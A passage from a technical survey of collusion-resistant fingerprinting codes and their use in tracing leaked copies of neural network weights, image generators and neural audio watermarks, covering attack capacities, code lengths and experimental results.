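Laarhoven (2014), in *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing*, calculated the capacities of five attacks, using earlier results by Huang and Moulin for interleaving. The table also covers joint decoders, which consider groups of recipients together. All the formulas are leading terms for large $c$ and $n$.

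| Attack | Best bias, simple decoder | Capacity, simple | Length, simple | Capacity, joint | Length, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaving | ½ | $0.72/c^2$ | $2c^2\ln n$ | $0.72/c^2$ | $2c^2\ln n$ |
| All-1 | $0.69/c$ | $0.69/c$ | $2.08\,c\ln n$ | $1/c$ | $1.44\,c\ln n$ |
| Majority vote | ½ | $0.46/c$ | $3.14\,c\ln n$ | $1/c$ | $1.44\,c\ln n$ |
| Minority vote | $0.69/c$ | $0.69/c$ | $2.08\,c\ln n$ | $1/c$ | $1.44\,c\ln n$ |
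| Coin flip | $0.35/c$ | $0.17/c$ | $8.33\,c\ln n$ | $0.32/c$ | $4.48\,c\ln n$ |

For $c = 10$ colluders and $n = 10^6$ recipients, $\ln n$ is 13.8. A distributor who knows that the coalition will use the all-1 attack needs about 290 positions with the matching simple decoder. The distributor needs about 2,800 positions against interleaving. The gap widens as the coalition grows, because the required length is proportional to $c$ for the all-1 attack and to $c^2$ for interleaving.

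Interleaving is so effective because each colluder has little influence on the result. A colluder's own symbol gets into the pooled copy with probability $1/c$, so $a_1 - a_0 = 1/c$ at every bias. When $a_1$ and $a_0$ are close together, the information is proportional to the square of this difference:

$$I(p) \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,(a_1-a_0)^2}{2p(1-p)\ln 2} = \frac{1}{2c^2\ln 2}$$

The bias cancels, which means that the distributor cannot get more evidence by choosing it cleverly.

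In a majority vote, a colluder's symbol decides the result whenever the others are tied. With nine colluders and a bias of ½, this happens with probability 70/256, or 27%, whereas interleaving gives each colluder an influence of 11%. For large coalitions, the influence under a majority vote shrinks only as $\sqrt{2/(\pi c)}$. Taking the median of numbers, by contrast, leaves each normally distributed mark with the same correlation as averaging does, $\sigma^2/c$. The difference arises because a coalition with binary symbols has to output a full-strength 0 or 1 even when the vote is close.

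The all-1 attack is equivalent to an older problem, group testing, which Dorfman introduced in the 1940s. A laboratory mixes samples from several people, and the test is positive if at least one of them is infected. Recipients correspond to people, colluders to infected people, and positions to tests. With a bias of $0.69/c$, the chance that no colluder has a 1 is about ½, so each test is as informative as possible. A pooled 0 then clears everyone who has a 1 at that position. For the simple decoder, Laarhoven gives these scores, up to a common factor:

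| | Pooled copy has 0 | Pooled copy has 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient has 0 | $+1$ | about $-1$ |
| Recipient has 1 | $-\infty$ | $+c$ |

In a deterministic attack, the colluders' symbols completely determine the pooled copy. If the distributor chooses the bias so that this copy has a 1 half the time, each position gives one bit of information about the coalition, all of which a joint decoder can use. Identifying $c$ colluders takes about $c\log_2 n$ bits, or about 200 positions in the example, whether the coalition takes the maximum, the median or the minority symbol.

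The difference between the two decoders is largest when three colluders use a minority vote. The pooled copy then has a 1 at a position exactly when an odd number of them do. If every bias is ½, the pooled copy is statistically independent of each colluder's codeword on its own, so a simple decoder cannot distinguish the colluders from other recipients. Nuida's code for three colluders uses this bias, but its decoder supplements the scores with a search for all groups of three whose codewords could have produced the pooled copy. With a million recipients and an error probability of one in a thousand, the code needs 349 positions, compared with 877 for the shortest earlier code that Nuida cites.

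Searching groups is expensive, however. A million recipients form more than $10^{17}$ groups of three, which is why most practical schemes use simple decoders.

### Why the distributor has to plan for the worst attack

The distributor chooses the biases and the length before sending out copies, and the coalition chooses its attack afterwards. A code designed for the wrong attack can fail completely. Suppose the distributor uses 290 positions with a bias of 0.069, expecting ten colluders to take the maximum, but they use interleaving instead. A typical colluder then has a 1 at about 17 positions where the pooled copy has a 0. Any one of these positions is enough to clear the colluder under the scores above, so the distributor catches nobody. If the colluders take the minimum, the pooled copy is almost all 0s and contains practically no information about them.

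A distributor worried only about the maximum and minimum attacks can again double the length, this time by using each polarity at half of the positions. About 580 positions would then be enough against either attack, but the coalition could still use interleaving.

At least this mistake doesn't endanger innocent recipients. Laarhoven's matched decoders use log-likelihood scores, which compare the probability of a recipient's symbol $x$ given the pooled symbol $y$, if the recipient is guilty, with its ordinary probability:

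$$s = \ln\frac{P(x \mid y,\ \text{guilty})}{P(x)}$$

An innocent recipient's symbol is independent of $y$, so the expected value of $e^{s}$ is

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\frac{P(x\mid y,\ \text{guilty})}{P(x)} = 1$$

whatever the coalition wrote. The expected value of $e^S$ for the total score $S$ is therefore also 1, and by Markov's inequality, $S$ exceeds $\ln(n/\varepsilon)$ with probability at most $\varepsilon/n$. The limit on false accusations holds for every attack, but the guarantee of catching a colluder requires the attack to be the one that the distributor assumed.

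For an unknown attack, Huang and Moulin modelled the choice of biases and attack as a game between the distributor and the coalition. For large coalitions, the solution is for the distributor to draw biases from the arcsine density and the coalition to use interleaving. Arcsine biases keep the capacity from falling below about $0.72/c^2$ under any attack allowed by the marking assumption, and interleaving keeps it from rising above that value for any choice of biases. Furon and Pérez-Freire (2009), in *Worst case attacks against binary probabilistic traitor tracing codes*, had already derived the worst attacks for several classes of colluders and found the majority and minority votes "largely suboptimal" by comparison.

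*Collusion-resistant fingerprinting of parallel content channels* (Joudeh and Škorić, 2022) extends the solution to colluders who attack $L$ television channels at once, each member watching one channel at a time. The colluders' best plan is to spread evenly over the channels and use interleaving on each. This multiplies the distributor's information rate by $L^2$, because only $c/L$ of the $c$ colluders attack each channel.

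A distributor can plan for interleaving without losing protection against weaker attacks. In a companion paper with the same main title, Laarhoven (2014) showed that the log-likelihood decoder built against interleaving achieves the best possible rate for unknown attacks. Its scores are

$$g = \begin{cases} \ln\!\left(1+\dfrac{1-p}{cp}\right) & \text{both symbols are 1}\\[2mm] \ln\!\left(1+\dfrac{p}{c(1-p)}\right) & \text{both symbols are 0}\\[2mm] \ln\!\left(1-\dfrac1c\right) & \text{the symbols differ}\end{cases}$$

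The logarithm also makes Tardos's cut-offs unnecessary, because rare matches no longer dominate an innocent recipient's total. The symmetric score gives a shared 1 a thousand times as much weight at a bias of one in a million as at a bias of ½. For ten colluders, the logarithmic score gives it only about 120 times as much.

The lengths of 290 and 2,800 leave out the extra length needed to keep error rates small at realistic values of $n$. Laarhoven gives correction factors for decoders that know the attack. With a million recipients, a total risk of one in a thousand of accusing an innocent recipient, and a 90% chance of catching a colluder, these factors raise the length to about 590 for the all-1 attack and 7,600 for interleaving.

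### Estimating the attack from the pooled copy

Although the distributor cannot know the attack when marking the copies, the pooled copy provides evidence of it. If the coalition follows the rule $\theta_z$, it writes a 1 at a position with bias $p$ with probability

$$\Pr[y=1\mid p] = \sum_{z=0}^{c}\binom{c}{z}p^z(1-p)^{c-z}\,\theta_z$$

The distributor knows the biases and can check how often the pooled copy has a 1 at positions with similar biases. With ten colluders and a bias of 0.1, the share of 1s is about 65% for the all-1 attack, 33% for coin flips, 10% for interleaving and well under 1% for a majority vote. A minority vote also gives about 65% at this bias, but at a bias of 0.9 it gives 35%, while the all-1 attack gives practically 100%. The distributor can fit $\theta_z$ to these frequencies and then score recipients with the matching decoder.

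Laarhoven calculated how much this could save if the distributor uses arcsine biases and estimates the attack perfectly. The formulas come from numerical evaluation and, except for interleaving, grow as $c\sqrt c\,\ln n$. For ten colluders, a million recipients and a simple decoder, they give:

| Attack | Distributor knows it before marking | Distributor learns it from the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaving | 2,760 | 2,760 |
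| All-1 | 290 | 800 |
| Majority vote | 430 | 1,050 |
| Minority vote | 290 | 290 |
| Coin flip | 1,150 | 2,260 |

The all-1 attack requires a longer code in the last column because most positions reveal little about the colluders when the biases follow the arcsine distribution. The pooled symbol is highly uncertain only at biases between roughly 0.02 and 0.2, and about a fifth of the positions fall in this range.

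These figures are rough for a coalition of ten. For the minority vote, the corresponding formula for joint decoders gives about 190 positions, which is impossible because even a distributor who knows the attack in advance needs 200. Laarhoven also concedes that perfect estimation may be unrealistic. A distributor cannot plan on a shorter code, because the coalition may use interleaving. Estimating the attack can instead widen the margin against weaker attacks or let the distributor trace a larger coalition than planned.

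### Real-valued copies and imperfect marking

The theory so far assumes that every pooled symbol is a 0 or a 1, but a coalition that combines pixels or other numbers can produce any value in between, which may help the distributor. If ten colluders average their copies without adding noise, the value at each position shows exactly how many of them have the high level. At positions with a bias of ½, this provides about 2.7 bits of information, whereas a binary symbol provides at most one. In principle, a joint decoder could then identify the colluders from about 75 positions. Rounding to 0 or 1 discards the extra information, although added noise would destroy much of it anyway.

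Noise has a more serious effect where the colluders' copies agree. Compression, reading errors or deliberate noise can turn a shared 1 into a 0, which violates the marking assumption. The calculation of the expected score shows what this costs. If $\theta_0$ and $\theta_c$ can take any value, the coalition's expected total under the symmetric score is

$$\frac{2m}{\pi}\,(\theta_c-\theta_0)$$

If the distributor misreads a fraction $r$ of the shared symbols, the colluders' scores are multiplied by $1-2r$. The spread of an innocent recipient's score doesn't change, so the code must be $1/(1-2r)^2$ times as long, which is 56% longer at an error rate of 10% and four times as long at 25%. Innocent recipients remain protected as long as the noise doesn't depend on their codewords.

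Group testing gives similar results for codes built against the all-1 attack. Laarhoven analysed additive noise, in which the pooled copy has a 1 with probability $r$ even when no colluder does. Under dilution noise, each colluder's 1 is lost with probability $r$, and the copy has a 0 if all of them are lost. At $r = 1\%$, additive noise reduces the simple capacity by about 1.4% and dilution noise by about 3.5%. But the decoder has to allow for the noise, because under the noiseless scores a single missed 1 would clear a guilty recipient.

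Colluders may also make a symbol unreadable. Nuida's decoder sets an unreadable symbol to 1 with probability $p$ and to 0 otherwise, the same way a new recipient's symbol is generated. Nuida also cites a general method that protects a code when colluders erase a limited number of the symbols they agree on.

Etesami and Kiyavash tested a different kind of attack, in which the coalition first tries to recover the unmarked original. The attack relies on the marks taking only a few known values. If the levels are −1, 0 and 1 and two copies differ by 2 at some position, one copy must carry −1 and the other 1, so the colluders can work out the original value exactly. Where the largest difference is smaller than 2, they choose the most likely explanation. For several kinds of marks, a coalition whose size grows only logarithmically with the number of components recovers the whole original with high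 probability.

Colluders can locate binary marks wherever two of their copies differ, but with Tardos's codes and arcsine biases, the copies of five colluders all agree at about 49% of positions, and those of ten at about 35%. Etesami and Kiyavash therefore had the coalition add random changes at these positions, along with noise across the whole signal. In simulations with five colluders, Tardos's detector accused innocent recipients more often under this attack than under averaging, majority votes or minority votes with the same noise power.

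This doesn't contradict Tardos's theorem, because the attack breaks the marking assumption. The detector also applied a threshold meant for 0s and 1s to noisy real numbers. The variance of an innocent recipient's score is the sum of the squared pooled values, so large noise values alone can cause false accusations. Rescaling the scores would avoid this part of the problem, but the detector would still lose evidence at the positions where the colluders agree.

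## The first marked network weights, 2018–2024

A trained neural network is a long list of numbers, its weights. A distributor can mark these much like the components of an image, and recipients can combine their copies weight by weight. Nobody looks at the weights, so no just-noticeable difference limits how far a mark may move them. The marked network only has to keep doing its task well. The first researchers to mark individual copies of networks borrowed codes from the media literature and tested them almost exclusively against averaging.

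### Training bits into a layer

The basic technique comes from Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*. They found that changing the weights of a finished network directly, as one would add noise to pixels, makes it worse at its task. They therefore embed the bits during training, which adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs. Their version adds a second term to the loss:

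$$E(w) = E_0(w) + \lambda E_R(w)$$

$E_0$ is the ordinary loss, $E_R$ is large when the bits read from the weights are wrong, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The distributor reads bit $j$ from the weights $w_1, \dots, w_M$ as

$$b_j = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_i X_{ji}\,w_i \ge 0, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

Each row of the secret matrix $X$ is a direction, and the sum is the projection of the weights onto it. Large networks have more weights than their task requires, so training can usually find values that perform well and give every projection the right sign.

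Uchida and colleagues mark a convolutional layer, whose weights form small filters that slide across the image. Reordering the filters doesn't change the network's output if the next layer is reordered to match. The distributor averages the weights over all the filters before reading the mark, so that a pirate can't scramble it by reordering them.

They compared three kinds of matrix. In the "direct" design, each row picks out one averaged weight, and the bit is that weight's sign. In the "diff" design, each row takes the difference between two averaged weights. In the random design, which became the standard, every entry comes from a normal distribution with mean 0, so each bit is spread over all the weights. The test network sorted small photographs into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and the mark had 256 bits in 576 averaged weights. The network's error rate was 8.04% without a mark,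 7.97% with the random design, 8.21% with the direct design and 8.37% with the diff design.

*A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) reports that the same 576 averaged weights can hold as many as 1,024 bits without reading errors. This is possible because each bit fixes only the sign of a projection, and $M$ numbers can usually satisfy up to about $2M$ random sign conditions. The survey also reports that embedding another 256 bits with a different matrix caused many errors in the original mark.

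Uchida and colleagues mainly wanted to prove ownership, which requires only one mark. But they noted that an owner could embed a different mark in each recipient's copy by fine-tuning it (training it a little further).

### DeepMarks

Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar (2018), in *DeepMarks*, combined this technique with the block-design codes that Trappe and colleagues had developed for images. Recipient $j$'s mark $f_j$ is again a sum of orthogonal signals $u_i$ with plus or minus signs, but here the signals are short vectors with as many entries as the code has bits. The distributor fine-tunes each copy with the loss

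$$L = L_0 + \gamma\,\mathrm{MSE}(f_j - Xw)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, so training pushes the projected weights $Xw$ towards the recipient's mark. To read bit $i$, the distributor correlates $Xw$ with $u_i$. This is the same as projecting the weights onto a single secret direction, $d_i = X^{\mathsf T}u_i$. Uchida and colleagues' training only fixes the signs of the projections. DeepMarks also fixes their size, at +1 or −1, which it needs because the AND rule depends on telling a full-strength 1 from a diluted one.

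The 2019 conference version, *DeepMarks* by Chen, Rouhani and colleagues, used a small network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and a larger one for CIFAR-10. Its main code, a (31, 6, 1) design, has 31 bits, serves 31 recipients and identifies any coalition of up to five. The detection threshold was 0.85, above the 0.6 that an average of five colluders' copies can reach at a position where their bits differ.

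Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 random coalitions of each size and averaged their weights in the marked layer. For coalitions of up to five, the distributor identified every colluder and accused nobody else, as the theory predicts. Marking didn't reduce accuracy, which was 92.03% on CIFAR-10 compared with 91.85% for the original network. Averaging didn't reduce it either, as accuracy was 92.14% when three colluders averaged the marked layer and took all other layers from one member's copy.

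In that three-colluder test, DeepMarks identified the coalition every time, while separate marks of the kind Uchida and colleagues used identified it in only 3.84% of cases. The comparison overstates the older marks' weakness, because they came with no rule for tracing colluders and Chen and colleagues therefore chose at random among all the coalitions that could have produced the pooled bits.

DeepMarks also survived pruning, in which a pirate sets the smallest weights to zero, even when this removed 99% of the marked layer. Overwriting, in which colluders embed their own new marks, was more effective. When they did this in the right layer before averaging their copies, detection of small coalitions dropped sharply. Chen and colleagues tested only averaging as a way of combining copies.

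### Why a maximum of weights is not a maximum of bits

*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) lists the maximum and the median of corresponding components among the attacks that holders of several model copies might use. The effect of the maximum on the mark depends on how the distributor reads the bits.

With the direct design of Uchida and colleagues, the maximum attack is close to the all-1 attack. If either of two colluders has a positive averaged weight, the pooled averaged weight is positive too, because the mean of the larger values is never below the larger of the two means. The pooled copy therefore has a 1 wherever either colluder has one. Some shared 0s may also become 1s, which would violate the marking assumption. With the difference design, if one copy has the values $+a$ and $-a$ at the two weights and the other has $-a$ and $+a$, the maximum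 is $+a$ at both, so the difference is zero and the bit is lost.

As with overlapping signals in an image, the maximum of two weights is their average plus half their absolute difference, $|w_1-w_2|/2$, but in the random design this extra term has an expected projection of zero. If the distributor had drawn the secret matrix with every sign reversed, training would have had to push the two copies apart in the opposite directions. The absolute difference would be the same, but its projection would have the opposite sign. This assumes that other differences between the copies, such as random variation in training, are also as likely to be positive as negative.

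So the decoder receives roughly the average plus noise. The minimum gives the same average with the noise subtracted. As with images, Stein's lemma extends this to larger coalitions if the marks are normally distributed.

The effect of the noise depends on the size of the layer. Suppose two copies differ only by the smallest change that gives them their separate marks, and their codewords differ in $k$ bits. Each reading then has a random error of about $\sqrt{k/N}$, where $N$ is the number of weights the distributor projects. Two codewords of the (31, 6, 1) code differ in 10 bits, so with 576 weights, as in the layer that Uchida and colleagues tested, the error is about 0.13.

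Under these assumptions, DeepMarks' threshold of 0.85 would be too strict. A shared 1 has an expected reading of 1, a little over one standard deviation above the threshold, so the distributor would miss about one in eight shared 1s and leave innocent recipients under suspicion. A threshold of 0.5 would separate the two levels well for two colluders but would be too low for five. The distributor could also choose secret directions whose entries sum to zero, which removes the constant part of the noise. This would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.08 and the misses at the 0.85 threshold to about one in thirty.

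### When small shifts add up

Chen and colleagues' accuracy figures show that a network still works when colluders average its weights. For images, the distributor has to assume that colluders can also use any other value between the smallest and largest in their copies, because each such value looks right on its own. That argument doesn't carry over to weights, because a network adds up the effects of thousands of them.

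Each output of a layer is a sum of weights multiplied by inputs, $\sum_k w_k x_k$. This sum is another projection of the weights, but the inputs aren't secret random numbers with balanced signs. In many networks the inputs are never negative, because the previous layer replaces negative values with zero.

Suppose, for example, that an output has 4,096 inputs, all equal to 1, and that the weights in five copies carry independent, normally distributed marks with standard deviation $\sigma$. The largest of five such marks averages $1.16\sigma$, so taking the maximum raises every weight by about this much and the sum by about $4{,}760\sigma$. Averaging partly cancels the marks and typically shifts the sum by only $29\sigma$.

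| Operation on five copies | Typical disturbance of the sum |
|---|---|
| None (a single marked copy) | $64\sigma$ |
| Average | $29\sigma$ |
| Median | $34\sigma$ |
| Interleaving | $64\sigma$ |
| Randomized negative | $86\sigma$ |
| Maximum | $4{,}760\sigma$ upward |
| Minimum | $4{,}760\sigma$ downward |

If the original weights have random signs and typical size $s$, the unmarked sum is typically about $64s$. Taking the maximum shifts the sum by that much when the marks are only about 1.3% of the size of the weights. The median does not cause this problem, because it is as likely to lie above the original weight as below it.

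Real layers can be much less sensitive. If the inputs are +1 and −1 at random, the shifts mostly cancel and the maximum disturbs the sum by only about $86\sigma$. Normalization also helps if it subtracts an average. All the outputs of a fully connected layer receive the same inputs, so they shift by nearly the same amount, and subtracting the mean across outputs removes most of that shift. Normalization that only rescales the values does not remove it.

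The coalition can also correct the upward shift. It knows the maximum and the average of its copies at every weight, so it can compute the mean gap between them across the layer and subtract it from every weight. If the marks are equally strong throughout the layer, the remaining disturbance is about $43\sigma$, less than that of a single marked copy. A distributor therefore shouldn't rely on the accumulated shift as a defence.

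### Tardos codes in a network's answers

DeepMarks requires access to the weights of the suspect network. If a pirate offers the network only as an online service, the distributor can send it inputs and see its answers but can't inspect its weights. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023), in *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, therefore gave each copy two marks, one in its answers and one in its weights.

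To mark the network's answers, the distributor generates 1,000 special inputs, called triggers, and trains each copy to memorize a secret list of labels for them. The test network recognized handwritten digits, so each trigger could have any of ten labels, and each recipient's codeword was a list of 1,000 digits from a ten-symbol version of the Tardos code. Here, the marking assumption is that the pooled network gives each trigger a label that at least one colluder's copy was trained to give it.

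A network made by averaging colluders' copies can give a trigger a label that none of those copies gives, and Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González measured how often this happens. They trained 100 copies from the same starting weights and, for each coalition size, averaged the weights within each of 500 random coalitions. The averaged network gave such a label on 4.3% of triggers with two colluders and 5.6% with six. Pruning 80% of the weights after averaging raised these rates to 31.7% and 29.0%. The distributor still caught at least one colluder in every test, though it needed more queries.

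The averaged networks seemed to choose labels by something close to a majority vote. The distributor caught colluders with fewer queries when the code made all ten labels about equally likely for each trigger, a choice that suits majority votes. This choice is risky because such a code can give colluders negative scores if they use a minority vote.

Using the same triggers for everyone also saves queries. With 100 recipients and a single leaker, the distributor needed 18 queries on average, compared with about 600 if every recipient had separate triggers. When the triggers were ordinary pictures of digits, merged copies tended to answer with the correct digit, which erased the mark. Tracing by triggers failed altogether when copies started training from different random weights.

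The mark in the weights uses no binary code. Each recipient $j$ has a vector $s_j$ of length 1, orthogonal to everyone else's, and training aligns the secret projection of the weights with it. The distributor scores a suspect network by

$$r_j = \frac{w^{\mathsf T} D\, s_j}{\lVert w^{\mathsf T} D\rVert}$$

where $D$ is the secret matrix. If $c$ colluders average their copies, each contributes $1/c$ of a unit vector, and the sum of these contributions has length $1/\sqrt c$. Dividing by that length gives each colluder an expected score of $1/\sqrt c$, or 0.41 for six colluders, while innocent recipients average zero.

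The marked layer had 73,728 weights and the projection had 1,000 dimensions, so a maximum attack would add little noise to each score. If the copies differed only by their marks, taking the maximum of six copies would lower each colluder's expected score from 0.41 to about 0.38, and innocent scores would vary by only about 0.01. Random differences from training would add to the noise. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González didn't test this attack. They reported results for averaging and mentioned that interleaving behaved similarly in preliminary runs.

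### Federated learning

In federated learning, many data owners train a shared network without handing over their data. Each computes updates on its own data, and a central aggregator combines them. All the participants receive copies of the network during training, so any of them could leak one. A single pirate could also join under several names to collect several copies.

In *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing*, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2024) had the aggregator put both kinds of mark in the copies of 100 data owners. The digit-recognition task, the network and the attack (averaging by coalitions of two or six) were the same as before. Because the updates now came from differently marked copies, they could carry traces of one recipient's mark into everyone else's copy.

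The marks in the weights still worked. With an accusation threshold of 0.11, the distributor identified every member of every coalition, even after six colluders had pruned the pooled network. (A random direction in 1,000 dimensions would give an innocent recipient a score with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so this threshold is roughly 3.5 standard deviations above zero.)

The triggers failed almost completely against collusion. Each copy answered its own triggers perfectly, and the distributor could trace a copy that one person leaked unchanged. But when two colluders averaged their copies, the distributor identified neither in 497 of 500 cases, and with six colluders it identified none in any of 500 cases. The triggers probably failed because training stored their answers in a few weakly active neurons, which didn't survive averaging.

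Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González fixed this with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training and forces the network to spread what it memorizes. The distributor then caught a colluder in every test. Even when six colluders pruned the pooled network, catching one took only 97 queries on average. A version that used less computation, by refreshing the marks less often towards the end of training, needed 140.

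A follow-up, *Collusion-resistant Black-box Watermarking in Federated Learning through Weight Relevance Analysis*, further reduced the number of queries in most tests by scaling the weights so that the triggers relied on the weights most important to the main task. It also raised the size of the largest coalition to ten. The task was still digit recognition and the attack was still averaging, so it remains open whether tracing by triggers would be practical for larger networks and harder tasks.

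### Marks in generated images

If a network generates images, the distributor can read the mark from those images without seeing the weights or sending special inputs. *The Stable Signature* (2023) describes how to fine-tune the final stage of an image generator so that every image it produces carries a 48-bit mark. When two recipients averaged the weights of their copies, the bits on which the copies agreed survived, and the others came out random. The marking assumption held for this attack, although the designers hadn't planned for it.

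Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *AquaLoRA*, found the same with a different embedding. They point out that a pirate can replace the final stage of an open image generator with a clean one, so they put the mark in the U-Net, the central component of the Stable Diffusion generator. They merged two marked copies in equal parts and recorded the average value of the bits extracted from its images:

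| | Second copy has 0 | Second copy has 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First copy has 0 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| First copy has 1 | 0.47 | 0.97 |

Where the copies agree, the merged network gives the wrong bit 3–4% of the time, compared with about 4% for a single marked copy. Merging therefore does almost no damage to shared bits, which is good evidence that the marking assumption can hold for bits read from a network's outputs.

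This result follows from how AquaLoRA builds the mark. It adds a correction $A\,S\,B$ to the original weights, where $A$ and $B$ are the same for every recipient and only the diagonal matrix $S$ depends on the recipient. Each bit that equals 1 adds a fixed vector to the diagonal of $S$. Averaging two copies therefore gives exactly the weights of a copy in which the bits that differ between them are set to one half, and the extractor reads those bits as 0 or 1 about equally often.

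The maximum of two copies equals their average plus half the absolute difference at every weight, and this extra term generally doesn't correspond to any setting of the bits. The extractor is also a trained network rather than a linear projection, so the symmetry argument doesn't determine its output for the maximum. The merge test is therefore evidence only about averaging and about the median of two copies, which equals their average.

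Fei, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Retraining-free GAN Fingerprinting via Personalized Normalization*, avoided fine-tuning a separate copy of an image generator for every recipient. They added one layer that multiplies the generator's internal values by scaling factors and adds offsets. Two small networks compute the factors and offsets from a recipient's 128-bit mark, so the distributor can produce a new copy in about a tenth of a second. The copies are identical everywhere else, however, so two colluders who compare theirs can immediately see where the mark is.

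Fei and colleagues mixed two copies of a generator in different proportions, and image quality stayed roughly constant. With equal shares, about 75% of one colluder's bits and 83% of the other's matched the bits read from the images. They expect both figures to approach 50% over many pairs of marks. But two random marks agree on half their bits, so if those bits survive and the rest become random, the average should be 75%, which fits the measurements better. They didn't try taking the maximum of the copies' scaling factors and offsets, which would raise the factors and offsets at the same time. A successor for diffusion models, *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026), instead aims to make the combined generator unusable.

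Both *The Stable Signature* and Fei and colleagues suggest adding codes designed for tracing colluders, but the marks are short for this purpose. By the rough formula for the symmetric Tardos score, a code for 1,000 recipients needs about 270 bits against two colluders and 1,700 against five to keep the total risk of accusing an innocent recipient at one in a thousand. When Feng and colleagues extended their mark from 48 to 100 bits, the share of bits read correctly from a single copy fell to 90%.

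## Tracing colluders in language models and learned watermarks, 2025–2026

Marks in audio are often even shorter than those in generated images. A distributor can train one neural network to hide a payload of a few bits in a recording and another to read it back. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when recipients combine these sound files, rather than network weights.

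The tests covered five systems and 300 ten-second speech recordings. Four of the systems carry 16-bit payloads, and the fifth, TimbreWM, carries 10 bits. Each colluder's copy had a different payload and decoded correctly on its own. Coalitions of 2, 3, 5 or 8 then averaged their copies sample by sample, and tracing counted as a failure if the decoded payload belonged to none of them. With only two copies, it failed in 87.7% to 99.7% of trials, depending on the system. Averaging barely reduced quality. When one of five copies was up to 50 milliseconds out of step, the average failure rate was still above 96.5%.

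Most of this failure is simple arithmetic. Suppose the decoder works as well as one could hope and returns, at each position, the bit of a randomly chosen colluder. With two colluders, the output then matches a given colluder's bit with probability 3/4, the share expected for the mixed image generators of Fei and colleagues. It matches that colluder's whole 16-bit payload with probability $(3/4)^{16}$, or about 1%. The chance that it matches neither colluder is therefore

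$$1 - 2\cdot\left(\tfrac34\right)^{16} \approx 98\%$$

For 10 bits, the same calculation gives about 89%. The measured rates are close to these values, so they provide little evidence about how well the marks survived.

These systems do not use a collusion-secure code. The tests treat every possible payload as some user's identity and look up the decoded payload directly. Short random payloads like these have never been collusion-secure, with or without neural networks. A code's rate is the number of bits needed to name a recipient, divided by the length of the codeword. Anthapadmanabhan and colleagues proved that the best rate for a binary code is between 0.25 and 0.322 if it must resist two colluders, and between 0.083 and 0.199 if it must resist three. A system that assigns all 65,536 values of a 16-bit payload has a rate of 1, which is above both upper bounds.

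In TimbreWM, the clearest case, the lack of an anti-collusion code explains practically all of the tracing failure. When eight colluders averaged their copies, the decoder followed the majority at every untied position in all 300 trials. It therefore kept every bit that all eight shared, as the marking assumption requires, but tracing still failed in 92.0% of trials. A majority vote on random 10-bit payloads should fail in about 84%, 88% and 91% of cases for three, five and eight colluders, and the measured rates were 84.7%, 88.0% and 92.0%.

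### How long a payload would have to be

Nuida, Fujitsu and colleagues (2009), in *An improvement of discrete Tardos fingerprinting codes*, shortened Tardos's codes to about 3% of their original length for two colluders, 4.3% for four and 4.8% for six. With a million recipients and an error probability of one in a thousand, those ratios correspond to roughly 250, 1,400 and 3,600 bits. For three colluders, Nuida gives these lengths for the later code that also searches groups of three:

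| Recipients | Error probability | Code length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.009 | 135 |
| 300 | $10^{-11}$ | 420 |
| $10^6$ | $10^{-3}$ | 349 |
| $10^9$ | $10^{-6}$ | 556 |

The audio systems carry 10 or 16 bits, and one of the image-generator schemes carries 48. Even the smallest requirement in the table is almost three times 48 bits.

The formulas for large coalitions are only rough for small ones. The capacity formula $0.72/c^2$ gives rates of 0.18 for two colluders and 0.08 for three, both below the ranges that Anthapadmanabhan and colleagues proved, so it overstates the code length a small coalition requires. Their limits don't rule out a useful 48-bit code for a hundred recipients and two colluders. Nuida also mentions codes designed for exactly two colluders, which are shorter than the general ones. But no code of 10 or 16 bits could safely serve thousands of recipients.

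Audio has the advantage that a recording can carry a long codeword in successive segments. At 16 bits per ten seconds, a 250-bit codeword would take less than three minutes. This would work with a decoder like TimbreWM's, but two of the other systems have a further problem.

### Decoders that change shared bits

AudioSeal, WavMark and TimbreWM read a score for each bit. VoiceMark and WMCodec first assign the recording to a class in an internal representation and then translate the class into bits. To test the effect of this difference, Liu, Li and colleagues mixed pairs of copies whose payloads differed at a single position, in varying proportions. AudioSeal returned one of the two payloads in 299 of 300 trials. When the proportions were nearly equal, VoiceMark often returned neither, so it must have changed bits on which both payloads agreed.

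This breaks the marking assumption, and secure codes tolerate few such errors. Nuida and colleagues relaxed the assumption to let a small share of the agreed positions change. In their numerical examples for two colluders, that share is 0.5% of the codeword, whereas a single wrong bit in a 16-bit payload is already 6%. One possible solution is to treat each segment's payload as one symbol from a large alphabet. The wide-sense marking assumption would then allow the decoder to return a payload that none of the colluders had, wherever their payloads differ. Identical payloads would still have to survive averaging, and nobody seems to have built such a code for these systems.

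The table gives results for all five systems. The last two columns are for a framing attack described below.

| System | Tracing failure, 2 copies | Bits that follow the majority, 8 copies | Framing success, 8 copies | Framing success after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 99.0% | 84.9% | 43.6% | 2.4% |
| WavMark | 96.7% | 95.0% | 54.4% | 4.4% |
| TimbreWM | 87.7% | 100% | 92.3% | 0.0% |
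| VoiceMark | 93.7% | 61.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| WMCodec | 99.7% | 62.5% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

A randomly chosen colluder's bit would match the majority at about 69% of the positions without a tie. VoiceMark and WMCodec have lower agreement rates.

### Framing an innocent user, and a confidence screen

A coalition that knows its own payloads and those of other users can try to steer the decoder towards an innocent person. It gives copy $i$ a weight $a_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and tries to make

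$$\gamma_j = (2t_j-1)\Big(\sum_i a_i b_{ij} - \tfrac12\Big)$$

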